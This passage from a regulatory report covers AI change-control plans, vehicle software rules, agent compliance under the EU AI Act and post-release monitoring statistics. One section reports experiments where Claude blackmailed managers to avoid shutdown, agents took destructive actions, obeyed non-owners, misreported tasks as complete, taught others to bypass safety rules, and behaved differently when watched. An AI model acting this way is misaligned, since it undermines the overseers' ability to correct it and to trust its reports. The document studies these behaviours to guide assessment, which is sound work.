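A comparison between versions can also miss a fault that both share. Each version identified only 11.8% of the IPF patients whose lungs still worked well. An update that performs as poorly as its predecessor in such a group can still pass a non-inferiority test there.

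The sources disagree about when the plan began. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues date it to the original authorisation, but the FDA's summary describes it as an addition to the original device. The timing matters because a margin counts as set in advance only if the company chose it before seeing the new version's results.

### How many devices have a plan?

The FDA had authorised over 1,247 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Few have change plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where hospitals already store many images that a manufacturer can use to retrain and test a model.

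In a more recent research letter, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that most manufacturers still don't use the plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the letter calls this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. That may be true for some manufacturers, but a plan is useful only for changes that would otherwise need a new application, so a manufacturer that rarely makes such changes gains little from writing one.

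FDA's guidance covers software that learns continuously and updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for those updates. FDA doesn't appear to have authorised any device that deploys its own updates without a person's approval, though the public summaries give too little detail to be sure. Fibresolve's plan is closer to the hiring company's quarterly retraining, with a pause for testing before each release.

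### How small losses add up

A plan can approve a series of updates that are each acceptable and still end with a much worse device. If every version may be up to *m* points worse than the one before, the total loss after *n* updates can reach

*n* × *m*.

If each update may score up to one point below the version before it, ten updates can lose ten points. The hiring company's quarterly releases could widen its gap in the same way. Statisticians call this decline "bio-creep", a term from trials in which a new drug only has to be about as good as the last one. If the manufacturer compares every version with the original instead, the total permitted loss stays at one point.

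Tests also make mistakes. Suppose a test wrongly passes a bad update 5% of the time, and a manufacturer submits 20 bad updates, each with an independent test. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If most of a manufacturer's updates are good, there are fewer bad ones that could pass the test by mistake. But reusing one set of patients can make the problem worse, because the tests are no longer independent. If the set happens to contain few difficult cases, the same kind of bad update may pass every time.

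Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies for a program that sorts patients into ill and healthy. They counted an update as acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies) and lowered neither by more than 5 points.

In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Every proposal met the rule when compared with the current version, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the program's average sensitivity at the end.

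| Approval policy | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, under a shared error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version only with the previous one led to a loss of about seven points in the first simulation. Comparing it only with the first version prevented that loss but allowed the manufacturer to lose later gains. For example, a version with 75% sensitivity would pass because the first version had 70%, even if patients already had a version that reached 80%. Only the last policy did well in both simulations.

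FDA's guidance comes close to that policy by recommending that manufacturers test each version against both the original and the latest one. By law, a company seeking clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to a device with a change plan must use the version from before the planned changes as the reference. However, a modified version can serve as the reference once FDA has cleared it in a later application, so the reference can still change gradually.

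The shared error budget deals with mistakes in testing. The simplest method is to divide one allowance among all the tests. To keep the total risk from 20 bad updates at about 5%, each test may wrongly pass a bad one only 0.05 / 20 = 0.25% of the time, since

1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

Stricter tests need more data. To keep an 80% chance of recognising a good update, the manufacturer would need roughly

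((2.81 + 0.84) / (1.64 + 0.84))² ≈ 2.2

times as many patients per test, where the numbers are the normal-curve values for the two error rates and for 80% power.

A fixed allowance eventually runs out, so Feng and colleagues applied theirs to a moving window of 15 steps and capped the expected number of bad approvals in any window at 0.2. Each test uses part of the allowance, which the manufacturer gets back when the test drops out of the window. In one variant, the manufacturer also earns extra allowance by proving that a version is better than the previous benchmark.

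Stricter checks can also delay updates that would help patients. When every proposed version was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 79.0% with no checks, 77.1% with comparison to the last version, and 75.3% with the stricter error budget.

All these results came from a stable population. When Feng and colleagues made the versions' relative quality change over time, the error-budget policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the first version left unchanged. Updates that looked better on recent patients turned out worse on the next ones. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier method controls errors only if the data distribution stays the same, and looks for methods that work when it changes.

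Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review a device thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic procedure. This resembles CERRE's proposal for periodic checks under the AI Act. The compromise seems sensible because the experts could also check whether the original test still represents the people who use the device, which comparing versions cannot show.

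### Vehicle types and software updates

Carmakers face the same problem on a larger scale, since one wireless update can change the steering or braking of a million cars overnight. In most of the world outside North America, an authority approves a vehicle type, and the manufacturer then builds cars that match it. A UN body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, sets the rules. Countries that apply a UN regulation accept each other's approvals under it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead.

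The World Forum adopted UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, and UN Regulation 156, on software updates, in June 2020. The EU has applied both to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. They join an assessment of the company to an assessment of the product:

1. An approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses the manufacturer's management system and issues a certificate for up to three years.
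2. The manufacturer applies for approval of a vehicle type, which it can't get without a valid certificate. The authority also checks the vehicle itself, for example whether it rejects an update that someone has tampered with.
3. Before each later update, the manufacturer works out whether it affects anything the authority approved, or adds a function that the approved vehicle didn't have. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which can extend the approval or demand more tests. Otherwise, the manufacturer records its reasons and releases the update.

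Regulation 156 also introduced software identification numbers, each for a particular UN regulation. The number for steering, for instance, covers all the software relevant to the steering approval, and the manufacturer changes it when an update affects that approval. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare it with the approval documents, but the hiring assistant has no equivalent number to check.

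A car must also be able to return to the previous software version or put itself into a safe state if a wireless update fails halfway. FDA only asks device makers whether they have a plan to undo an update.

Under Regulation 155, manufacturers must report at least once a year on what their security monitoring has found, including new kinds of attack, and confirm that their protections still work. If a manufacturer loses its certificate, the authority can withdraw the approvals that depend on it. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car didn't meet the regulation's cybersecurity requirements.

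Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 certification, the UN scheme includes checks on the product, and a manufacturer can't sell the vehicle without approval. One weakness it shares with the AI Act is that the manufacturer first decides whether an update matters. An authority that audits the records may not find a wrong decision until the update has reached every car.

### Automated driving

The first UN rules on automated driving covered narrow functions. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, let a car keep its lane by itself at up to 60 km/h on roads such as motorways, and the World Forum later raised the limit to 130 km/h. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and brake while the driver stays responsible. It requires manufacturers to monitor these systems in use and report serious incidents to the authority.

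A much broader regulation would cover vehicles that do all the driving in the conditions they are designed for. The UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for a vote in June. A UN regulation enters into force at least six months after countries receive formal notice of it, so manufacturers could not use this one before the end of 2026. The working party also prepared a parallel text for countries, such as the United States, that don't use type approval.

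The draft combines several kinds of evidence because no test track can reproduce every situation on the road. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, which the authority audits, and must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The authority checks this argument against tests on tracks and public roads. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, report serious events quickly and send regular summaries, so that the authority can compare the safety case with what happens in traffic.

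Reports from the manufacturer are useful only if they are complete, and investigators found fault with Cruise's reports after its robotaxi accident. An authority can rely less on the manufacturer by comparing its reports with police records and insurance claims, which exist because a collision usually leaves damage and witnesses. This kind of check is harder for systems that rank job applicants, because an unfair ranking seldom leaves physical damage or witnesses.

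### What general-purpose AI lacks

These schemes have made it possible to approve changing products, but that does not prove that patients or road users are safer. Few manufacturers use FDA's plans, and the study of Fibresolve's update covered 300 past patients but did not examine the effects on later care. The table shows some of the conditions that allow regulators and companies to operate the schemes.

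| Condition | Fibresolve | A car's software | A general-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow purpose | Help diagnose one lung disease in adults | Functions such as steering and braking | Almost any task that involves text |
| Agreed right answers | A specialist panel's diagnosis, with tissue samples for 94.7% of the test patients | Physical measurements, such as stopping distance | Available for some tasks only |
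| Control over versions | Imvaria runs the software itself | The manufacturer issues updates, and inspectors can read the version from the car | The supplier controls the model, and companies that build on it may get little notice of changes |
| Outside review before sale | FDA | An approval authority | The AI Act requires no conformity assessment of the model itself |

The hardest problem is a language model's broad purpose. Imvaria has to show that two numbers haven't fallen too far, but retraining a language model might change how well it drafts contracts, explains medicines and finds faults in software. Suppose the developer tests 1,000 abilities and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a decline. A new version that is as good as the old one at everything would fail about 50 tests. The developer would have to decide which failures to ignore, or require stronger evidence of a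 decline and miss some small ones.

Even a system with a narrow purpose may lack usable data on whether its predictions were right. Feng and colleagues discuss a blood test for cancer whose results influence what doctors and patients do next, so it may be impossible to learn what would have happened otherwise. Hiring has the same problem, because an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

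Developers could use change plans for particular properties of a general-purpose model, such as how often it refuses to help with a specified kind of attack. That would be worthwhile, but passing the tests would show only that those properties had stayed within their limits, not that the new version was as safe as the old one for every use.

The hiring assistant falls in between. Its provider could write a plan for retraining the ranking component, compare each release with both the March version and the latest one, and split one error budget across the 12 releases in three years. Keeping the total risk at 5% would take about twice as many test applicants per release as a single test at that level. The provider would still lack an outside reviewer like FDA.

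## What is lost when a system chooses and combines its own actions?

FDA's change plans work because a manufacturer can list the changes it expects and test each one. An agent's provider can list the agent's built-in tools, but not everything the agent will do with them, so testing the parts separately gives only weak evidence of how the whole system will behave. The provider can still document and enforce limits on the agent's actions, data and permissions. Those limits prevent some harms completely, but an agent can still cause harm within them.

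### Ten trillion sequences

Suppose the hiring company expands its assistant from three tools to 20, adding web search, video calls, reference checks and so on. A run of ten steps can then follow any of

20¹⁰ ≈ 1.02 × 10¹³

sequences of tool calls, or about 10 trillion. At a million test runs a day, the company would need about 28,000 years to try each sequence once, without varying the wording of a single email.

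The company can test a sample of tasks instead of every combination of actions, just as a kettle's manufacturer doesn't test every combination of voltage, water level and room temperature. If the company runs 10,000 realistic tasks and finds no breach of confidence, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 500,000 tasks a year, that would still allow up to 150 breaches, but the company could compare this figure with its own limit and run more tests to try to lower the figure.

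This calculation holds only if the tasks in use resemble the tasks in the test, which is hard to ensure for an agent. The assistant's situation at step six depends on what it did at step five, and employers keep inventing tasks and connecting new software. If the assistant can write its own tools, it may also end up with more than the original 20. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, lists the shift from human-written to AI-written tools as one of five developments that increase risk.

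Testers can narrow the search by looking at capabilities instead of sequences. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examines pairs of "skills", which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. The researchers define forbidden patterns of capabilities, then look for pairs in which neither skill matches a pattern alone but the two together do. If F is a forbidden pattern, and A and B are the capabilities of two skills, these are the pairs for which

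F ⊄ A and F ⊄ B, but F ⊆ A ∪ B.

For the hiring assistant, F might be "read personnel records" together with "send email outside the company". Twenty tools form 190 pairs, which a program can check in seconds.

A match doesn't prove that the agent will do anything wrong. The researchers call these pairs candidates, and measure separately whether an agent attempts the forbidden action. They assume that one agent can use every installed skill in a single session, a worst case that permissions and isolation can prevent. The bigger problem for the hiring company is that the assistant needs both abilities to do its job, so the company can't ban the pair. It has to separate proper uses from improper ones based on who receives the email and what it contains.

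### Permitted steps, unassessed use

Suppose an employer tells the assistant to fill a vacancy for a sales manager by Friday, and none of the applicants scores well. The assistant is allowed to read personnel records, rank people and email managers, so it reads the records of the current sales staff, ranks them for the job, and asks the head of sales whether the top three would be interested.

The company tested each of these steps. But the assistant has now evaluated employees for promotion, which the AI Act lists as a separate high-risk use. The employees never applied for anything, and nobody assessed the assistant for that use or decided to use it that way.

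The Act's rules on modification don't help much here, because the weights, tools and settings have not changed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests that providers record each relevant change with its date, the person responsible and a justification. A provider could record the date of the assistant's detour through the personnel files, but no one is responsible for it, and the only justification is the Friday deadline.

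CERRE describes the same difficulty with general-purpose assistants. An agent connected to a whole organisation's systems may contribute to a high-risk purpose even though no operator deployed it for that purpose. Under the Act, a company that gives a system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, but CERRE considers this rule "not well-suited" to purposes that emerge from the system's own behaviour. It asks the Commission for guidance on dividing responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation using it.

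One workable approach would be to hold each party responsible for the permissions it granted. The hiring company could have restricted ranking to people who had applied, so it should answer for not doing so. If the employer later gave the assistant access to a database that the company had never assessed, the employer should answer for the consequences.

### The hospital

The same problem can arise without an agent when several approved systems depend on each other. CERRE imagines a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors:

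- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients on the ward. It raises the alarm sooner for high-risk patients, and later for low-risk ones so that nurses don't get too many false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from System C's estimates.

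Each system has passed its own conformity assessment. System A's vendor then recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a change plan that the vendor declared in advance, so it probably needs no new assessment. However, the scores now mean something slightly different. Systems B and C may therefore receive inputs outside the range for which their vendors validated them, and System C can get worse even though it has not been changed.

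Some invented numbers show how. Suppose the update moves 80 of every 1,000 patients from the high-risk to the low-risk group, and eight of those 80 later deteriorate. If System C misses 10% of deteriorating patients at its strict setting and 30% at its loose one, it will miss

8 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 1.6

more of them per 1,000 patients. There would also be fewer false alarms, so the hospital might accept the trade, but only if someone noticed that it was making one.

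Engineers can analyze such cases with assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies to combinations of agents. Each component has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption is true. If all the guarantees together imply all the assumptions, the properties of the parts carry over to the whole. In the hospital, System C's assumption is that "low-risk" still means what it meant during validation. System A's vendor never guaranteed that, because its change plan protected only the accuracy of the scores, not their meaning for other products.

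The hospital could therefore solve much of its problem by contract. System A's vendor could promise notice before the scores shift, and System C's vendor could state which shifts its product tolerates. Agents are harder to cover by contract because the classical method assumes that the same message always produces the same output, and an agent's output can vary. A vendor could guarantee a probability instead, but estimating that probability again depends on whether the test tasks resemble real ones.

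The same paper suggests restricting a group of agents to the overlap of their individual limits. This makes sense for operating conditions, such as the kinds of patient every system was tested on. It is too strict for permitted actions. If one agent may only read records and another may only send email, the overlap is empty and the group can't do either.

Only the hospital can see all four systems at once, and it didn't build any of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts combinations of agents by who can control them. One organisation may govern every agent, several may share agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. In each successive case, more of the available controls are beyond the deploying organisation's reach. The hiring assistant would be in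 the last case if it arranged an interview with an applicant's personal agent, which neither the hiring company nor the employer could inspect.

Impact assessments have a similar gap. Nannini and colleagues point out that when one agent delegates work to others, the first agent's assessment may not include the people those other agents affect, and that ISO/IEC 42005 has no method for including them. The AI Act requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems after release, where relevant, but System C is already monitoring patients by then.

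### What the draft guidelines would change

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, would settle how to classify many combinations. If several AI systems form part of a larger one and their joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision", the draft treats them as one system. A module that would be exempt alone loses the exemption if the combined system influences key aspects of the decision. The same applies to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Procedural functions can stay exempt if they are genuinely separable and don't feed outputs that materially influence the decision.

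Human review doesn't take a system off the high-risk list either. One of the draft's examples is a system that checks applicants' backgrounds, including their social network history, and flags some as risky. It counts as high-risk even though a person formally reviews each file, because the flags heavily influence who advances. The hiring assistant's web search could easily become such a check.

These rules wouldn't settle the case of the sales manager, because the test depends on the product's *intended* purpose, which the provider has to assess before sale. A general-purpose agent advertised for almost any task might still be covered, since under the draft such a product is assumed to have high-risk purposes too. But promotion would not be an intended purpose of a recruitment assistant whose documents consistently limit it to applicants, regardless of what it did in this case.

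Classification also doesn't determine who should assess a combination. The hospital's systems are all high-risk already, so calling them one high-risk system would not establish who, among the four vendors and the hospital, has to test the connections.

### Can a high-risk agent comply with the Act?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that some agents can't. They separate three ways in which an agent's behaviour may vary after release:

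| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Consequence under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated adaptation | Choosing from a documented set of tools, looking up documents, using earlier messages in a session | No modification, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it |
| Continued learning | Updating weights on data from use | Possibly a substantial modification, unless the first assessment covered it |
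| Emergent drift | New ways of using tools, memory that gradually shifts behaviour, evading oversight | Unclear, because the provider may be unable to tell whether the agent has left its assessed limits |

The argument depends on the last row. A provider has to show that its agent still behaves as assessed. An agent's outputs vary from run to run, so a strange result may be ordinary variation or the start of a real shift. To tell which, the provider needs a record of the tools, memories and rules in force at the time, and has to be able to replay the run. Without both, it can't show that it meets the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring. Nannini and colleagues therefore conclude that providers can't currently place high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" on the EU market.

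The conclusion applies only to drift that is untraceable. A provider that can't detect drift can't prove there is none, so the conclusion is close to true by definition, and it doesn't amount to a ban on agents. Nannini and colleagues describe how to make drift traceable, with regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparison with the assessed baseline, and thresholds that trigger a reassessment. How many providers can do this well remains in dispute. Nannini and colleagues have some reason for pessimism, since they find no mature published methods for evaluating the behaviour of groups of agents. In April 2026 they described the requirements as already binding, but the Digital Omnibus has since moved the start for hiring systems to December 2027.

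They also make a deeper criticism of product law. The Blue Guide's test for software changes was designed for separate events, such as a firmware update, while an agent that accumulates memory changes continuously without any release. This seems right, and better logs alone won't fix the problem, because someone still has to choose when to compare the agent with its baseline.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) focuses more on what the Act requires providers to measure. Measuring accuracy requires a right answer, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct. Consistency has the same weakness because it usually means that accuracy stays stable. Robustness is more relevant to agents, but the Act describes it mainly in terms of backups and fail-safes. Deployers choose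 an agent's tools and permissions but have few duties concerning its performance. The companies that make the tools mostly fall outside the Act's main categories.

Their opening example is a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the losses matter little now. The contrast between the two offices is still relevant because assessment before sale relies on results from one place holding in another.

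The accuracy problem is more serious for some tasks than for others. The company can check whether the hiring assistant booked the interview at the agreed time, and it can measure the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates. It is much harder to score whether the assistant should have consulted the personnel files.

Gardhouse and colleagues seem too pessimistic about Article 9, on risk management. They argue that it doesn't adequately address harms that providers don't foresee, because it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. But withholding a permission is a design measure, and it also guards against unforeseen behaviour. An assistant without access to payroll can't look up salaries there, whatever plan it comes up with.

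### Documenting limits instead of behaviours

The AI Act's rules apply to agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are "sufficient to cover AI agents". Gardhouse and colleagues accept this, and describe the problem as one of "regulatory fit" rather than scope. A provider can know that Article 15 applies and still not know what accuracy means for a ten-step task. The Commission also calls its own thinking on agents "only preliminary".

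A better reply is that providers can document what the agent is unable to do, instead of listing its behaviours. Nannini and colleagues themselves recommend this, and tell providers to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The limits have to be enforced outside the model. An agent may delete files despite a prompt telling it not to, but it can't delete anything through a software interface that has no delete function.

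For the hiring assistant, such limits might look like this.

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking tool accepts only people who applied for the vacancy | Ranking current staff for promotion without their knowledge | An unfair ranking of the applicants |
| The assistant can email only the applicants and one recruiter | Messages to managers about their staff | A confidential detail in an email to an applicant |
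| It can't open personnel files while it has an email to an applicant in progress | Copying directly from a file into the email | Repeating something it noted down earlier |
| A recruiter approves every rejection | Fully automatic rejections | A recruiter who approves 200 at once without reading them |

An assessor can test the first two limits by attempting the forbidden action. If the software enforces them properly, they hold for all 10 trillion sequences, even after the supplier replaces the language model, which a list of tested behaviours could not guarantee.

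The last column is harder to deal with. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on agents which found that agents can do harm using only permissions they legitimately hold, and that current defences don't prevent this. Limits work well when the harm comes from an agent reaching something, such as a database or a bank account, but less well when it comes from poor judgement in a task the agent is supposed to do. The hiring assistant's whole purpose is to judge applicants.

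Developers already use some of these measures. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) studied 35 developers of agent products. Nine controlled which data or tools their agents could reach, and 14 checked whether the agents had completed their actions correctly. Some also restricted combinations of tools to keep sensitive data out of the wrong services. The true shares may be higher if some developers left out measures they used, but access control was evidently not universal.

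Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want oversight to move to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools. This is sensible because software at that level can detect that the assistant opened a personnel file three steps before it wrote to an applicant, which the email tool alone cannot do. Gardhouse and colleagues also want rules to pay more attention to an agent's tools, permissions and interfaces, so the Act's critics and defenders largely agree on what to inspect. They disagree more about whether the present law gets anyone to inspect it.

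### Does memory count as learning?

The Act's exemption for pre-determined changes has a special rule for systems that "continue to learn" after release. The hiring assistant's weights stay fixed between releases, but it keeps notes from earlier sessions, which may change how it ranks people. What its provider has to document depends on whether this counts as learning.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that what governments and companies call an agent's memory is not learning in the machine-learning sense. This memory is either old logs pasted into the model's input or documents retrieved from a database, and neither changes the model's parameters. The paper criticises a New South Wales government framework for claiming that agents "adapt continuously through learning".

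This description of the engineering is accurate, and it matters in practice because a provider can delete a misleading note in a second, whereas removing something from a model's weights is difficult. But the Act's preamble describes learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions, without mentioning parameters. An assistant that starts to favour graduates of two universities after noting who got promoted has adapted how it ranks people, and a rejected applicant is affected in the same way whether the change is in a text file or in the weights.

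The narrow reading, under which stored notes aren't learning, would also let a provider argue that they are merely data and that the system hasn't changed, however differently it behaves after a year. It would be better to treat memory as continued learning whenever it lasts beyond a session and can affect decisions about other people. The provider could still use the exemption, but it would have to specify in advance what the assistant may store and for how long, and test the assistant both with an empty memory and with a year's worth of notes. Neither the Commission nor the courts have settled whether such memory counts as continued learning.

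*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a related design, a credit agent intended to fit the exemption. Only the harness, the software around the model, may change, and each change must pass a measured check before it takes effect. The researchers map this arrangement onto Article 43(4). Rewriting a harness arguably isn't learning either, but the check gives an assessor something definite to examine. The check doesn't make the whole agent compliant, however. The researchers acknowledge that their design has no mechanism for monitoring bias and that their test data include no protected attributes, which would be a fatal omission in a hiring system.

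### When agents went beyond the plan

Agents in experiments have done things that nobody planned. In one experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues, Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and access to the emails of a simulated company. Claude read that managers planned to shut it down, which would have prevented it from pursuing the goal. It then threatened to reveal personal information from the emails unless they cancelled the shutdown. Limiting which databases the agent could reach would not have stopped this, because the information came from emails it was allowed to read.

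Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who attacked working agents to find their weaknesses. The agents had email, lasting memory and direct command-line access. Some took destructive actions or obeyed people who weren't their owners. Some reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed it wasn't, and one compromised agent taught others to bypass safety rules. An assessor therefore has to check what an agent did, not just what it reported, and test agents together if customers will use them together.

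Neither study shows that a conformity assessment failed, because nobody had assessed the agents for sale under the AI Act. CERRE explains that the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Shapira and colleagues were trying to make the agents fail, so their results don't measure how often agents sold for ordinary office work exceed their limits.

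Testing each product alone would also miss some behaviour of software in ordinary commercial use. Gardhouse and colleagues cite adaptive pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which colluded to raise margins at customers' expense. Collusion takes at least two sellers, so an assessor who tested one station's software alone could not have observed it.

Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring but behave differently otherwise. An agent that recognises a pre-sale test could therefore pass it without revealing how it will behave at work. Limits enforced outside the model don't have this weakness, but they can fail in other ways. During some of Anthropic's security tests, Claude models broke into outside systems because a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Assessors should therefore try to break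 the limits before release instead of relying on the provider's description of them.

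## What can continuous monitoring detect, and how fast?

Monitoring can reveal a large fault within days if someone can quickly tell good outputs from bad ones. A small rise in errors may take months to confirm, and a year without a recorded failure is weak evidence that very rare harms won't occur. Even a fast alarm comes too late for an action that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential email.

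### What the law requires

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists what the logs must contain, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. It has no such list for hiring tools, so the provider decides which events to record. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short in hiring, where an employer can take a year to find out that it hired the wrong person.

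Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance, and to use it to check that the system still complies. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider has to write it before the first sale. The original Act set a deadline of February 2026 for a template. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page, the Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes one. The rules for hiring systems apply three months later, which leaves little time for a company that has to build new logging into its software.

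Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Discrimination in shortlisting job applicants could therefore count. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, or 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which can include unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, by CEN/CLC JTC 21, mentioned only infrastructure under the two-day limit, so a provider that relied on the draft could report a biased hiring tool too late.

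Reports usually go to a national authority. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, they go to the Commission's AI Office if the same company developed both the system and its general-purpose model, except in areas such as regulated products and policing. The hiring company uses another firm's model, so it would report to a national authority.

These deadlines depend on what the provider knows, so a company that looks less carefully will have fewer incidents to report. The duty to collect data actively should limit this, but only if authorities check monitoring plans before something goes wrong.

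### The logging standard

ISO/IEC 24970 will be the international standard for AI logs. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached its final draft by June 2026, while the European draft, prEN 18229-1, was still at the enquiry stage. The international standard supplies the technical detail, and the European one connects it to the AI Act. *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, an overview from the German engineering association VDE, says the European draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as changes in performance, from changes in its users or environment.

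CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, uses risk to determine which events a system should detect and log. The technical documentation must explain and justify the choice. A log entry can contain the time, the source, the type of event, the data involved and a severity rating.

Unlike the guidance in ISO/IEC 42001, the draft also recommends that log entries follow the order of events where technically feasible. It requires systems to make related entries traceable if that is necessary to manage risk.

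Even a careful provider will leave something out of its logs at first. According to the draft's introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". A monitoring plan therefore needs a way to add new events, and the provider should note when it adds them, because a sudden rise in recorded faults may only mean that the provider has started recording them.

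### Choosing what to measure

For each application, the hiring company could log the versions of the ranking component and language model, the applicant's rank, the notes and records the assistant read, its tool calls in order, and the recruiter's decision. Without the version numbers, the company might see that errors rose in June but not whether its own retraining or a new language model caused the increase.

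It then needs a measure for each requirement. None is perfect.

| Requirement | Possible measure | When the result is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of sampled shortlisting decisions that an experienced recruiter judges wrong | Within days | Whether the people hired do the job well |
| No unfair bias | The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates | The same week | Bias against other groups |
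| Human oversight | How often recruiters change a ranking, and how long they spend on it | The same day | Whether a recruiter who agreed had read the application |
| Security | The number of forbidden actions that the software blocked | Immediately | Harm through permitted actions |

The recruiter who reviews the sample shouldn't see the assistant's ranking, because it could influence the verdict. The sample also has to include applicants the assistant rejected, since employers never see how those applicants would have done the job.

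The correct answer, or "label", is often the hardest part to get. Reid and colleagues point out that AI agents do well at programming partly because software can check the result and errors show up quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified person's judgement. In monitoring, likewise, a failed interview booking is obvious within minutes, but a poor ranking may never become apparent.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects problems of this kind for NIST from 87 papers and three workshops with government, industry and academic experts. One of the papers describes labels after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Workshop participants also had trouble deciding what to compare a system with and how large a deviation should trigger a review. Some raised Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to become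 unreliable once people are under pressure to improve them. For example, if the hiring company rewarded recruiters for changing rankings, they might change good ones.

The NIST report is a useful guide to what practitioners find difficult, but its evidence is mostly opinions and excerpts from other work. It doesn't measure how often monitoring catches a real fault, or how quickly. Anthropic's first search of 141,000 transcripts missed one of four incidents, which suggests that a company shouldn't assume its monitoring finds everything. The hiring company could estimate its own detection rate by planting known errors among the decisions under review. If its reviewers caught 14 of 20, they probably miss a substantial share of real errors too.

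### How long it takes to detect a rise in errors

Suppose reviewers normally judge 5% of the assistant's shortlisting decisions wrong, and the company wants to know if that rises to 7%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of labelled decisions it needs is

((1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.07 × 0.93)) / (0.07 − 0.05))² ≈ 820,

where 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for a one-sided 5% test and for 80% power. If reviewers label 50 decisions a week, this takes over 16 weeks. The time depends heavily on the size of the rise.

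| Error rate rises from 5% to | Labelled decisions needed | Time at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,100 | 62 weeks |
| 7% | 820 | 16 weeks |
| 10% | 150 | 3 weeks |

These figures apply only if the company knows that the normal rate is exactly 5%. If the company also estimates that rate from a small sample, it will need more labels.

The company retrains its ranking component every 13 weeks, so it would replace each version before collecting enough labels to test that version to this standard. It could combine results from several versions, but a fault in one of them would then be harder to see.

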